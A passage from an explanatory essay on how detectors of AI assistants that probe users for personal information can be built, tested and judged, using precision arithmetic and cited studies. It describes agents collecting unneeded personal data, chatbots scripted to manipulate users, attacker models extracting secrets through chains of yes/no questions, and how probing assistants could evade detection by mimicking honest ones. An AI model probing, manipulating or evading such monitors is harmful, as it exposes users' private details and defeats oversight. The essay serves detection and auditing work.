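The rules in the last two rows have the same false-positive rate, but one catches 14 per cent of the illegitimate conversations and the other 90 per cent. A company that advertises a low rate of false alarms may have a detector that seldom flags anything.

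The definition also changes which conversations count as misses. In the 100 deliberate cases that the necessity rule did not flag, the operators sold answers to questions that the task required, as the hotel clerk did with the names of new parents. Judged by necessity, those conversations are legitimate and are not misses. By the same standard, a perfect detector of intent, which flagged exactly the 500 deliberate cases, would catch only 400 of the 9,000 conversations with an unnecessary question.

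Real software can produce the same reversal. *Do Phone-Use Agents Respect Your Privacy?* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that operate a phone for the user, on jobs such as booking an appointment. Its ten mock apps gave the agents chances to use personal data that the job didn't require. One form had an optional box for a date of birth between two required boxes, and another had a promotional panel with a second box for the phone number. The agents needed the user's permission for the more sensitive items, and a simulated user always gave it.

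Claude Opus 4.6 completed 82.8 per cent of the tasks, but only 47.2 per cent of tasks were both completed and scored at least 0.7 out of 1 for privacy. About 43 per cent of its completed tasks therefore scored below 0.7. The same calculation gives about 31 per cent for Kimi K2.5 and 56 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates are probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers designed the apps to elicit such failures. But nobody had told the agents to gather data, and Tang and colleagues attribute the failures to over-helpfulness. If a detector flagged all of these tasks, every flag would be correct under the necessity definition but a false alarm under the intent definition.

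### When probing is rare

If deliberate probing is rare, even an accurate detector will be wrong about most of the conversations it flags. Suppose a better detector catches 90 per cent of the 500 deliberate cases and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 99,500 legitimate conversations. It catches 450 cases and raises 4,975 false alarms, so its precision is 8.3 per cent.

For half of its flags to be correct, the detector could raise no more than 450 false alarms, a false-positive rate of about 0.45 per cent, or one in 220 legitimate conversations. The next table varies how common probing is and keeps the detector the same.

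| Probing conversations in 100,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 4,998 | 0.9% |
| 500 | 450 | 4,975 | 8.3% |
| 5,000 | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% |
| 20,000 | 18,000 | 4,000 | 81.8% |

There is no good estimate of how many commercial assistants probe on purpose, so we don't know which row is closest to the truth. A developer who tests a detector on equal numbers of probing and legitimate conversations will see a precision of about 95 per cent. That figure can't predict the detector's precision on a travel site, where the two kinds of conversation may not be equally common.

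*Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) reports measured results for a GPT-4o detector that warned people about possible privacy leaks while they worked with an AI agent. In 2,250 cases, the detector raised three false alarms and missed 61 leaks, giving a precision of 99.1 per cent and a detection rate of 83.8 per cent. These figures imply that about 17 per cent of the cases were real leaks. If the share had been 0.5 per cent, as in the invented example, the same error rates would have given a precision of about 72 per cent. Three false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely. If the true rate were three times as high, precision at the 0.5 per cent share would fall below 50 per cent.

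The researchers describe a smaller model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, as performing comparably to GPT-4o. It caught more of the leaks (95.8 per cent) with a precision of 89.6 per cent, and scored slightly higher than GPT-4o on the usual measure that combines the two. But if it judged the same cases, it must have raised about 42 false alarms to GPT-4o's three. With leaks at 0.5 per cent, its precision would be about 18 per cent, roughly a quarter of GPT-4o's, even though the two models look equally good when leaks are common.

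Both models also had an easier task than detecting probing, because they only had to recognise a leak, not the reason for it.

### How often do honest assistants ask?

The number of false alarms a rule raises depends on how often honest assistants ask the kind of question it flags. In 84.9 per cent of conversations, the benign assistants tested by Zhan and colleagues "rarely" requested personal data. "Rarely" may include some requests, so the share of benign conversations without personal questions could be lower.

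The other 15.1 per cent are about 19 conversations. If these all contained more frequent requests, a rule that flagged anything above "rarely" would have a false-positive rate of about 15 per cent. Among the 99,500 legitimate conversations in the example, it would raise about 15,000 false alarms. Even if it caught all 500 deliberate cases, its precision would be no higher than 3.2 per cent.

Older assistants appear to have asked few questions. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) had a language model label messages from two collections of real conversations, one with OpenAI's models and one with Bing Chat. The assistants asked for clarification in about 2 per cent of their turns, while users clarified something in 6 per cent of theirs. Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the assistants did. The assistants tended to guess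 what the user meant and answer at length, and 45 per cent of their turns contained more than the user had asked for.

Assistants have since come to ask more questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored them on asking clarifying questions, and 12 of the older models scored under 10 per cent. The newest models at the time, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2 and 81.4 per cent. A necessity rule that raised few false alarms in 2023 could therefore raise many more now, even if operators' motives haven't changed.

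An operator's instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.9 per cent, well above other models from the same period, but its score fell with almost any addition to the query, even an instruction to act as a helpful assistant. A detector tuned on a model without a system prompt may have quite different error rates once a travel site adds one.

Some of these extra questions are unnecessary. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) measured how often models over-questioned on tasks with missing information. Across settings, the rate was roughly 5 to 8 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 to 13 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it reached 29 per cent for gpt-oss-20B, a small open model. A low rate isn't always a good sign. The larger gpt-oss-120B hardly ever over-questioned on one group of tasks, but it gathered enough information in only about 5 per cent of them,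 compared with about 95 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

None of these studies singles out personal questions. For commercial assistants, the closest is Surfshark's *Harvesting or helping?* (2026), which compares how ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok respond to people who want help with a tax return. Surfshark sells a privacy product, so it has an interest in alarming results, but it explains its method. On 12 March 2026, it tried three opening messages on each chatbot, the shortest of which was "tax return". The simulated user then said "yes" to suggestions and "no" to requests for personal information.

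All three chatbots asked for details such as job, income or country. ChatGPT was the most persistent. It asked for the user's job and approximate income to estimate a refund, repeated the request when the user ignored it, and asked for more details. Nine conversations, each recorded once, aren't enough to estimate a rate, and Surfshark doesn't claim one.

They do show how hard it would be to score a detector that flagged ChatGPT here. Estimating a refund requires knowing the user's income, so the question looks necessary. But the user had typed only "tax return" and never asked for an estimate, so a strict auditor could call it unnecessary. Under the outcome definition, the question is legitimate because the user refused and revealed nothing. Under the intent definition, nobody outside OpenAI could say whether it was legitimate.

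Precision depends heavily on how often honest assistants ask unnecessary personal questions, which is uncertain. A necessity rule that flags all of these and catches 400 deliberate cases has a precision of 16.7 per cent if they occur in 2 per cent of conversations, but only 2.6 per cent if they occur in 15 per cent.

### Errors over a long conversation

A detector that checks every turn has many chances to make a mistake. Suppose it wrongly flags 1 per cent of an honest assistant's turns. If its errors are independent, the probability of no false alarms in 20 turns is 0.99^20, or about 82 per cent, so it wrongly flags about 18 per cent of 20-turn conversations. To bring that down to 0.45 per cent, the rate at which half of the flags in the earlier example were correct, it could make no more than one error in about 4,400 turns.

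A twenty-turn conversation is not unusually long. The 60 conversations that Zhan and colleagues checked by hand averaged about 27 turns. Even if only half of those turns were the assistant's, a 1 per cent error rate per turn would produce at least one false alarm in about 12 per cent of conversations.

But the errors won't be independent, because whatever confuses the detector once is likely to confuse it again. If it mistakes a health assistant's question about medication for probing, it will probably make the same mistake about the next question on dosage. Other events in conversations also cluster. In one of the collections that Shaikh and colleagues studied, the chance that a user's next message would correct or rephrase something rose from 12 per cent to 30 per cent once the user had done so before.

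The detector wrongly flags fewer conversations when its mistakes cluster. Suppose that 5 per cent of honest conversations are of a kind in which it wrongly flags 20 per cent of turns, and that it makes no mistakes in the rest. The average error rate is still 1 per cent per turn, but only about 5 per cent of 20-turn conversations contain a false alarm. With a 1 per cent error rate per turn, that share could be anything from 1 per cent, if all the mistakes fall in the same few conversations, to 20 per cent, if no conversation contains more than one.

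When false alarms cluster, the same people get them repeatedly. A woman who talks to an assistant about her diabetes every week might see a warning every time, while someone who only asks for recipes never sees one. Error rates per turn don't measure this, so testers should also count how many conversations and users get at least one false alarm.

### What transcripts can't reveal

Better software can reduce many of these errors, but a detector that reads only transcripts also faces a mathematical limit. Any such detector in effect sorts all possible transcripts into two piles, those it flags and those it doesn't. A certain share of probing conversations ends up in the flagged pile, and so does a certain share of legitimate ones. The largest gap between those two shares that any way of sorting could achieve is the total variation distance between probing and legitimate conversations. It is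 0 if both kinds of assistant produce every transcript equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. It follows that:

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ total variation distance

The true-positive rate is the share of probing conversations the detector catches. *Where's the liability in the Generative Era?* (2025) derives this limit for detectors of AI-generated content from Le Cam's lemma, a statistical result about the smallest total error any test can have. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) uses the same distance to cap how well a detector can tell AI text from human writing, and constructs a case in which a detector reaches the cap.

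If the distance between probing and legitimate conversations is 0.3, a detector that catches 90 per cent of the probing must wrongly flag at least 60 per cent of legitimate conversations. In the invented set, that means at least 59,700 false alarms for 450 catches. A more cautious detector could have higher precision. If three in ten probing conversations contained something an honest assistant would never say, the detector could flag only those and raise no false alarms, but it would miss the other seven in ten.

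The invented figures require a much larger distance. The necessity rule caught 80 per cent of the deliberate cases and wrongly flagged 7.6 per cent of the rest, which requires a distance of at least 0.72. The detector that catches 90 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent requires at least 0.85. If real probing resembles ordinary help, both examples overstate how accurately it can be detected.

The distance depends on which honest assistants we compare. A program that counted requests for personal data could probably have told the reciprocal assistants built by Zhan and colleagues from the benign ones, even though users rated the two kinds much alike. It would have more trouble telling the reciprocal assistants from an honest health assistant, which also asks a lot of questions. For two versions of Tom's chatbot that always wrote the same messages, the distance would be zero.

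*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that as AI systems get better at imitating human writing, the distance between the two kinds of writing shrinks and all detectors get worse. Probing assistants could escape detection in the same way, by learning to ask only what an honest assistant would ask.

This limit matters most for the intent definition, under which the same transcript can be legitimate or illegitimate depending on the operator's plans. Under the outcome definition, the transcript itself determines whether an answer reveals an attribute, once we agree on what counts as revealing. The distance is then 1, and mistakes come from a poor detector or disagreement about the standard. The necessity definition is nearly as favourable, although an auditor also has to know the user's task and how capable the model is.

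Reading more conversations from the same assistant loosens the limit. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) gives a formula for how quickly. If a single sample has a distance of δ, then n independent samples from one source have a distance of at least

1 − 2e^(−nδ²/2)

With δ at 0.3, 67 conversations are enough to guarantee a distance of 0.9. If δ is 0.15, it takes about four times as many. Pooling can't help if δ is zero, because the transcripts are identical no matter how many are pooled. Even when pooling helps, the auditor learns whether an assistant tends to probe, but not whether it probed Tom on Monday evening.

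### What the mistakes cost

A false alarm matters more in some conversations than in others. If a detector blocks "Who will be travelling with you?", a hotel assistant may book a room without a cot. The guest will be annoyed, but she can usually fix the booking with a phone call. If the detector misses a probing assistant, an advertiser learns that she has a six-year-old son, and she can't undo that.

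When the topic is money, blocking a question can lead to a wrong answer that looks right. For NerdWallet's *What AI Gets Right (and Very Wrong) About Taxes*, three staff members each asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same seven questions. The chatbots got a lot right but made assumptions about who was asking, and NerdWallet warns that personalised tax answers need more clarity. An assistant that can't ask whether someone is self-employed has to guess, and a person who relies on a wrong guess may not find out until the tax office writes to them.

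The harm from a false alarm depends largely on what the assistant does without the answer. In Surfshark's test, ChatGPT stopped offering estimates when the user refused to give details, while Gemini supplied a sheet of figures so that the user could do the sums alone. Blocking the income question would have harmed Gemini's user less. Failing to flag a probing question can also do harm, if a payday lender learns who is short of money this week.

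Medical questions are the most dangerous to block. At the rates in the earlier headache example, asking 100,000 people whether their pain came on suddenly would find 90 of the 100 bleeds in the brain. If a detector wrongly blocked that question 5 per cent of the time, the assistant would miss four or five of those 90 bleeds. If an outcome rule wrongly blocked it 39.7 per cent of the time, the assistant would miss about 36.

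People may not volunteer what the assistant failed to ask. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) compared an ordinary health assistant with one designed to seek context. People replied to the context-seeking assistant with clarifying details far more often, such as that a rash was itchy and painful. With the ordinary assistant, they were more likely to change the subject or end the conversation early. But failing to detect probing can do serious harm here too, as it did to the school cook who lost her job.

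These costs determine how precise a detector must be before it is worth letting it block questions. Blocking does more good than harm if

precision > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The costs in this table are invented, in arbitrary units, and another person might choose very different ones.

| Type of help | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Precision needed |
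|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 1 | 20 | 4.8% |
| Budget | 5 | 40 | 11.1% |
| Medical | 100 | 60 | 62.5% |

With these costs, the detector with a precision of 8.3 per cent should block questions about travel but not about budgets or health. That assumes it is equally precise in all three, which is unlikely. Honest health assistants ask the most intimate questions, so a detector will mistake them for probing more often than the others. An overall false-positive rate can hide this difference. A rate of 5 per cent over 100,000 legitimate conversations could mean 1 per cent of 90,000 conversations about travel and shopping, and 41 per cent of 10,000 about health.

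The detector could also show the user a warning and let the question through. A mistaken warning about a medical question does less damage than a block, because the user can still answer. If that damage is 5 units instead of 100, the precision needed for medical help falls to 7.7 per cent, which the detector just meets. But 11 out of 12 of its warnings would be wrong. Some users would stop reading them, and others might stop answering an honest assistant's questions about their symptoms, which would increase the damage from a false alarm again.

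## How can a detector be built and tested?

A single question from the assistant is the easiest evidence to get, but also the weakest. A detector makes fewer mistakes if it can use more than the text of a conversation, such as the operator's instructions and records, or the results of experiments on the assistant.

### From one question to the operator's records

A single question shows what information the assistant is requesting and how specific the request is. That is often enough to estimate what the answer will reveal, so the question is of some use under the outcome definition. For example, "Which hospital do you work at?" will usually reveal the user's employer. But the question alone doesn't show whether the user wants sympathy or help with a staff parking permit, so a detector given nothing else can't judge whether the question was necessary, let alone why the assistant asked it.

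Checking that a question is on topic doesn't solve this. The interview chatbot built by Li and colleagues uses language models as auditors. One checks that the chatbot's message stays on the subject and contains exactly one question. The other checks whether the conversation has covered a list of follow-up topics, and prompts the chatbot to ask more if it hasn't. The researchers added these checks because an early version skipped follow-ups and barely finished an interview.

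Neither auditor checks whether the researchers need the answer. In an interview about someone's job, "Which company do you work for?" and "Is it a large company?" are both on topic and well formed, so both pass. But the researchers could study how people use AI in job interviews without knowing the company's name. The follow-up auditor may even increase over-collection, because it keeps prompting for detail until the list is complete.

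A whole conversation shows the task, what the user has already said, and whether the assistant used the answers. It is the main evidence for the necessity and outcome definitions, and it sometimes hints at intent, as when Tom's chatbot offered counselling and never mentioned it again. It can also show that a series of small questions reveals more than any one of them. In *POLAR-Bench* (Zheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one AI model tried to extract protected details from another that held a user's document. Yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions were the most effective of the five approaches tested. The answers to "Is it one of the big hospitals?" and "Is it north of the river?" reveal little separately, but a few such answers together can identify Tom's employer.

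The system prompt and the operator's records are better evidence of intent. An instruction to find out whether each user has children is hard to explain in an assistant that only gives weather forecasts. "Always ask who is travelling, and save the answer" is much weaker evidence, and we would need to know who receives the saved answers. An outsider can sometimes investigate where answers go without seeing any records. She could open 200 new accounts, tell the assistant in a random half of them that she is expecting a baby in March, and compare how many pram adverts each half receives. If the numbers differed, the answer must have reached whoever chooses the adverts, though the assistant might still have asked for another reason.

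The reasoning that some models write before they reply is also imperfect evidence of intent, as OpenAI acknowledges in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra.

### Three controlled tests

Controlled tests provide the strongest evidence because they change one thing and measure the difference it makes. They work best with simulated users, which can repeat the same conversation many times.

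One test gives the assistant the answer before it asks. The tester prepares 500 requests for the weather in Lisbon, each with a short user profile that the assistant can read. In a random half, the profile mentions a wife and a six-year-old son. In the other half, it includes a detail of the same length that is unrelated to family. The tester then counts how often the assistant asks about the user's family in each half.

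Suppose an assistant asks about the user's family in 40 per cent of conversations when the profile doesn't mention one, and in 3 per cent when it does. This suggests that it asks to learn about the family, since it rarely asks when it already has the information. The reasoning is the same as in the counterfactual definition of intent. But an assistant that was only making small talk would also avoid asking about something it already knew. The questions it asks instead may help to distinguish the two. A chatty assistant might ask whether the user is looking forward to the trip, while one with a list of facts to collect might move on to income.

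The test is less useful for hotel bookings, because an honest assistant would also stop asking once it knew how many beds to book. Continued questions don't rule out probing either, since the assistant may have ignored the profile or may be checking that an old detail is still correct.

Another test extends the necessity auditor's reruns by trying several different answers. The tester stops a conversation just after the assistant has asked who is travelling, and makes several copies. In one the user says "just me", in another "my wife and our baby", and in another that he would rather not say. She lets the assistant finish each copy ten times, because its replies will vary even when the user's answer stays the same. The user's answer has changed the help only if the help differs more between copies than between runs of the same copy.

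If users get the same forecast whatever they answer, the question fails the necessity test. It may still be innocent, because the answer may matter only for a few users. A tester who tried "just me" and "my wife and me" on a hotel assistant, but never mentioned a baby, would wrongly conclude that the question was useless. Testers should also try rare answers, especially those that could affect someone's safety.

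If the help does change, the answer was probably relevant, but the change may be superficial. For example, "It will be 27 degrees, perfect for a family of three" mentions the user's family but gives the same forecast. An operator could also make an answer seem necessary by having the assistant refuse to help without it. Comparing the results with those of a good assistant that never asks the question would reveal both problems.

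The remaining test is to copy the assistant, delete a suspected instruction from the copy's system prompt, and give both versions the same simulated users. If the original asks about family in 40 per cent of weather conversations and the copy does so in 2 per cent, the instruction caused nearly all the questions. If the instruction does nothing to improve the forecast, this result is strong evidence of the operator's intent.

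If deleting a suspicious sentence from an assistant's instructions changes the questions it asks, that doesn't prove deliberate probing. The sentence may have had a harmless purpose, such as getting the assistant to suggest rainy-day activities for children. Deleting any sentence could also change how many questions a model asks, as the *HumanAgencyBench* scores suggest. The tester therefore needs another copy of the instructions in which an unrelated sentence of the same length replaces the suspicious one.

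Removing a reward is much harder, because the developer has to train a second model without it. If the second model asks fewer personal questions, the reward led the first model to ask more of them, though the developer may have meant only to encourage long or friendly conversations. If both models ask equally often, the questions may come from another reward or from the training data.

### What existing detectors measure

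The closest existing tools test for manipulation or leaked secrets, not for assistants that probe their own users. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used 660 prompts to test 14 models for six kinds of manipulative behaviour. Three language models judged the responses and found such behaviour in 48 per cent of them on average.

The six categories are favouring the developer's own products, fostering friendship to keep users coming back, dishonestly agreeing with users, posing as a person, producing harmful content, and changing a text's meaning while rephrasing it. None covers asking for personal information. The friendship category could also penalise rapport that a user wants. In one of its prompts, a user has had an awful day, has nobody to talk to and says he could use a friend. A chatbot that gives him the company he asked for could score badly.

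Kran and colleagues collected only one response to each prompt, so they couldn't observe follow-up questions. They also couldn't systematically test the private system prompts of commercial chatbots, where an operator would most likely put an instruction to probe.

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) applies five of the six categories to live conversations. The researchers put a cartoon dog beside a chat window. In some versions of the experiment, the dog barked when a language model detected manipulation in the chatbot's latest message. The 150 participants planned a week in Paris and researched a presentation for work. The researchers instructed the chatbot to manipulate participants 10 times over 28 turns, for instance by praising a hotel that was more expensive and lower rated than the alternative.

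The researchers first checked that the chatbot had followed the script. Two of them independently coded a random sample of 150 turns, without knowing that the script called for manipulation in 51. Each found manipulation in 45 of those 51, but only 40 were confirmed by both. Each also found it in 2 of the other 99. They agreed on whether manipulation was present in 90.7 per cent of all turns (kappa = 0.78). This suggests the script was a fairly reliable standard, but it doesn't measure how well the detector works.

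For the detector, the researchers tried nine openly available models on 90 turns and chose the best, Llama 3.3 70B. It matched the script on 92 per cent of those turns but only about 80 per cent in the experiment itself. For each participant in the experiment, it averaged 4.4 false alarms in 18 ordinary turns and 1.3 misses in 10 manipulative ones. The experiment's figures in the table are calculated from these averages.

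| Measured against the script | Selection test | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative turns caught | 93% | 87% |
| Ordinary turns wrongly flagged | 8% | 25% |
| Precision | 85% | 66% |

The detector caught nearly as much manipulation as before, but its false-positive rate tripled. Some of the extra flags may have been correct, because the chatbot could have manipulated people without being told to. But the coders saw this in only about 2 per cent of ordinary turns, so it can't explain much of the increase. Picking the best of nine models on a small test also tends to overstate the winner's performance. More than a third of the turns were manipulative, so precision would be far lower where manipulation is rare.

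*AI Watchdog* has no category for personal questions either. Its "sneaking" category covers topics that the user never raised, which might include the weather chatbot's question about family. It would probably miss "Which hospital is it?", because that question followed naturally from what Tom had said. In the scripted turn closest to privacy, the chatbot doesn't ask a question, but badly advises the user to include clients' names in the presentation.

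A detector that reads every conversation can create its own privacy problem. If another company hosts the detector, someone worried about telling the assistant's company that she is pregnant would have to share that with the detector's company too. The *AI Watchdog* prototype sent each exchange to a model that the researchers hosted. They chose from openly available models partly so that a later version could run on the user's device.

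### Why 93 per cent agreement may not mean much

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an assistant with access to someone's messages and documents would reveal that person's secrets to other people. A panel of three language models voted on whether it had. One human reviewer then judged 100 of the conversations and agreed with the panel on 93.

In all seven disagreements, the assistant had revealed part of a secret or given a strong hint. The reviewer didn't count these as leaks, because the researchers defined a leak as complete and explicit, but the panel sometimes did. If the definition included what someone could infer, the panel may have been right. For example, an assistant that says a friend will love the 80s theme has more or less revealed the surprise party, even if it never mentions the date.

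The agreement figure is also less impressive than it seems, because the panel found leaks in few conversations: 15.8 per cent when the assistants had an ordinary system prompt, and 5.1 per cent when the prompt told them to protect secrets. If the 100 conversations were typical, a judge that never flagged a leak would have agreed with the reviewer about nine times in ten.

The same problem appears in *DarkBench*, where Gemini 1.5 Pro judged whether chatbots had dishonestly agreed with users. It gave the same answer as human annotators 89 per cent of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. The behaviour was rare, so a judge and an annotator who both usually answered "no" would agree on most cases by chance. Anyone testing a detector of probing should therefore report how many illegitimate cases it caught and how many of its flags were right, as well as overall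 agreement.

### Labelled data from *POLAR-Bench*

*POLAR-Bench* may be the most useful starting point for training data because it separates the information a task requires from the information an attacker wants. In one example, an assistant must arrange an appointment about a painful knee. The task requires the reason for the appointment and the preferred clinic. The attacker also wants the patient's insurance number and a note about time off work for anxiety. A question about the clinic could therefore be labeled "necessary", and one about the anxiety "unnecessary and deliberate".

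There are 7,852 such samples in ten fields, including medicine, finance and travel. Some of the attackers pose as auditors or clinicians who need a private detail to find the right file, so the data should contain many pretexts. But one question can ask for both a required detail and a private one, so someone would still have to label each question.

The larger problem is that every sample contains an attacker, so a detector that flagged every conversation would get a perfect score. The data can't be used to measure how often a detector would wrongly flag an honest assistant. The attackers also question an AI agent that holds a document, rather than a person who might be embarrassed, change the subject or lie. In the published examples, they want exactly the fields that the task doesn't require. A detector trained on these samples would therefore have no examples of someone like the hotel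 clerk, who needs the answer for work and also sells it.

A researcher could fix part of this by running each task again with an honest assistant that wants only the required fields. Some of these assistants should also ask a few clumsy, unnecessary questions, or the detector will learn that every unnecessary question is deliberate. People would also have to check the lists of required fields, because Zheng and colleagues have not compared them with human raters' judgments. *POLAR-Bench* can therefore supply provisional labels for necessity and reliable ones for the attacker's goals, but not a complete test.

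### A fair test set

A fair test would consist largely of matched pairs. In each pair, two assistants do the same task and ask similar questions, but only one assistant's operator wants the answers for a purpose beyond the task. Both assistants should run on the same model, or the detector might learn to recognise a model's style instead of deliberate probing. Some pairs should have identical transcripts and differ only in the operators' records. A detector that reads only transcripts can't do better than chance on these pairs, so a score above chance would mean that something else in the test, such as a file name, revealed which assistant was probing.

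The honest conversations should include those most easily mistaken for probing, such as a nurse's intake questions about medication, alcohol and pregnancy, or a mortgage application's questions about income and debts. They should also include small talk, some of it with lonely users who welcome personal questions. If they included only simple requests, such as those for recipes or weather forecasts, the detector would look much better than it is.

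Each conversation needs separate labels for intent, necessity and outcome. The intent label should come from what the researchers told the assistant to do and what happens to the answers, because someone reading the transcript would often have to guess. For necessity, a panel can agree on the minimum information each task requires before seeing any conversations. For outcome, labellers can record what the user stated and what someone could infer from the conversation, then check the inferences against the user's real attributes.

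Labellers will disagree, and the results should show how often and about what. In *DarkBench*, the overall kappa for agreement between GPT-4o and the human annotators was 0.71, but it ranged from 0.42 for changing the meaning of a text to 0.96 for harmful content. Disputed conversations should stay in the test set and be scored separately. Removing them would make the test easier and exclude the cases for which people most need a detector.

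The final test should use assistants the detector's developers have never seen, with new operators, system prompts and models. Holding back some conversations from the assistants used in development isn't enough, because the detector may have learned patterns specific to those assistants.

The set also has to be large. If a detector raises no false alarms in 100 honest conversations, its true false-positive rate could still be almost 3 per cent (the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence). To show that the rate is below 0.45 per cent, the level at which half of the flags in the earlier example were correct, the detector would have to raise no false alarms in about 665 honest conversations. Showing this for health conversations would take about 665 honest conversations about health.

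### Judging a deployment

It is easier to tell whether an assistant tends to ask unnecessary questions than whether one conversation contained probing. Suppose a good reference assistant asks an unnecessary personal question in 15 per cent of conversations, and a suspect assistant does so in 25 per cent. One such question is weak evidence. If 1 per cent of assistants behave like the suspect and the rest like the reference, the question raises the probability that the assistant is like the suspect to only about 1.7 per cent.

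Over many conversations, the difference becomes clear. A standard formula gives the number needed from each assistant:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 0.25 and 0.15. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equally good assistants to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference of this size. The result is 247, or about 250 conversations per assistant. If the suspect's rate were 20 per cent instead of 25, the auditor would need about 900 per assistant.

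The labels don't have to be perfect to compare two assistants. Suppose the auditor's software correctly flags 80 per cent of conversations with an unnecessary question and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. The measured rates would then be about 24 and 16 per cent, and she would need about 440 conversations per assistant instead of 250. With that error rate, the software would still be no use for accusing an assistant over a single conversation.

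The tested assistant and the reference assistant must do the same tasks for similar users, and each conversation should come from a different person. An auditor who tests 100 honest assistants should expect two or three to look significantly worse than the reference by chance. She should therefore repeat the test before accusing anyone. A confirmed difference shows only that the assistant asks too much. To find out whether the operator wants the answers, she would need the operator's records or a test that removes the suspicious instruction.

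### Matching the response to the evidence

If the only evidence is one odd question, the user's best response is to ask for a reason. Asking "Why do you need to know which hospital?" takes one message, and an honest assistant can usually answer it. The reason may be false, but it gives the user something to check. If Tom had asked, the chatbot might have mentioned counselling sooner, and he could have noticed that it never looked into any.

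When a question seems relevant but too precise, the detector can suggest a less revealing answer. Software built by Li and colleagues suggested replacing details with placeholders or vaguer wording, such as "young adult" for "18 years old". People who received these suggestions removed 41.2 per cent of the personal details from their interviews. The chatbot had already received those details, but a detector could make the same suggestions before the user presses "send".

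A warning makes sense when a conversation shows a pattern, such as repeated requests after a refusal. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, people followed the chatbot's manipulative suggestions 71.7 per cent of the time without warnings and 53.7 per cent of the time with warnings they could dismiss. When people had to write a reply to each warning, they followed 63 per cent of the suggestions, which was not significantly different from the rate without warnings.

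The dismissible warnings worked even though people who saw them were no more likely to report manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80 per cent of participants never flagged a manipulative message. The researchers measured only decisions that followed manipulation, so we don't know whether the false alarms put people off good advice. They also didn't test whether warnings make people reveal less about themselves.

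An audit is the right response when an assistant asks unnecessary questions more often than a good reference does. The operator can then fix a badly designed assistant, and an auditor with access to the records can try to find out whether the design was deliberate. Users don't have to do anything and don't lose useful questions during the audit.

Blocking needs the strongest evidence, such as an instruction to collect family details and a test showing that the questions stop when that instruction is removed. Even then, it may be better to block the misuse of the answers than the questions themselves. If a hotel sells a nappy company the names of guests who ask for a cot, a regulator can stop the sale and still let the clerk ask who needs one.
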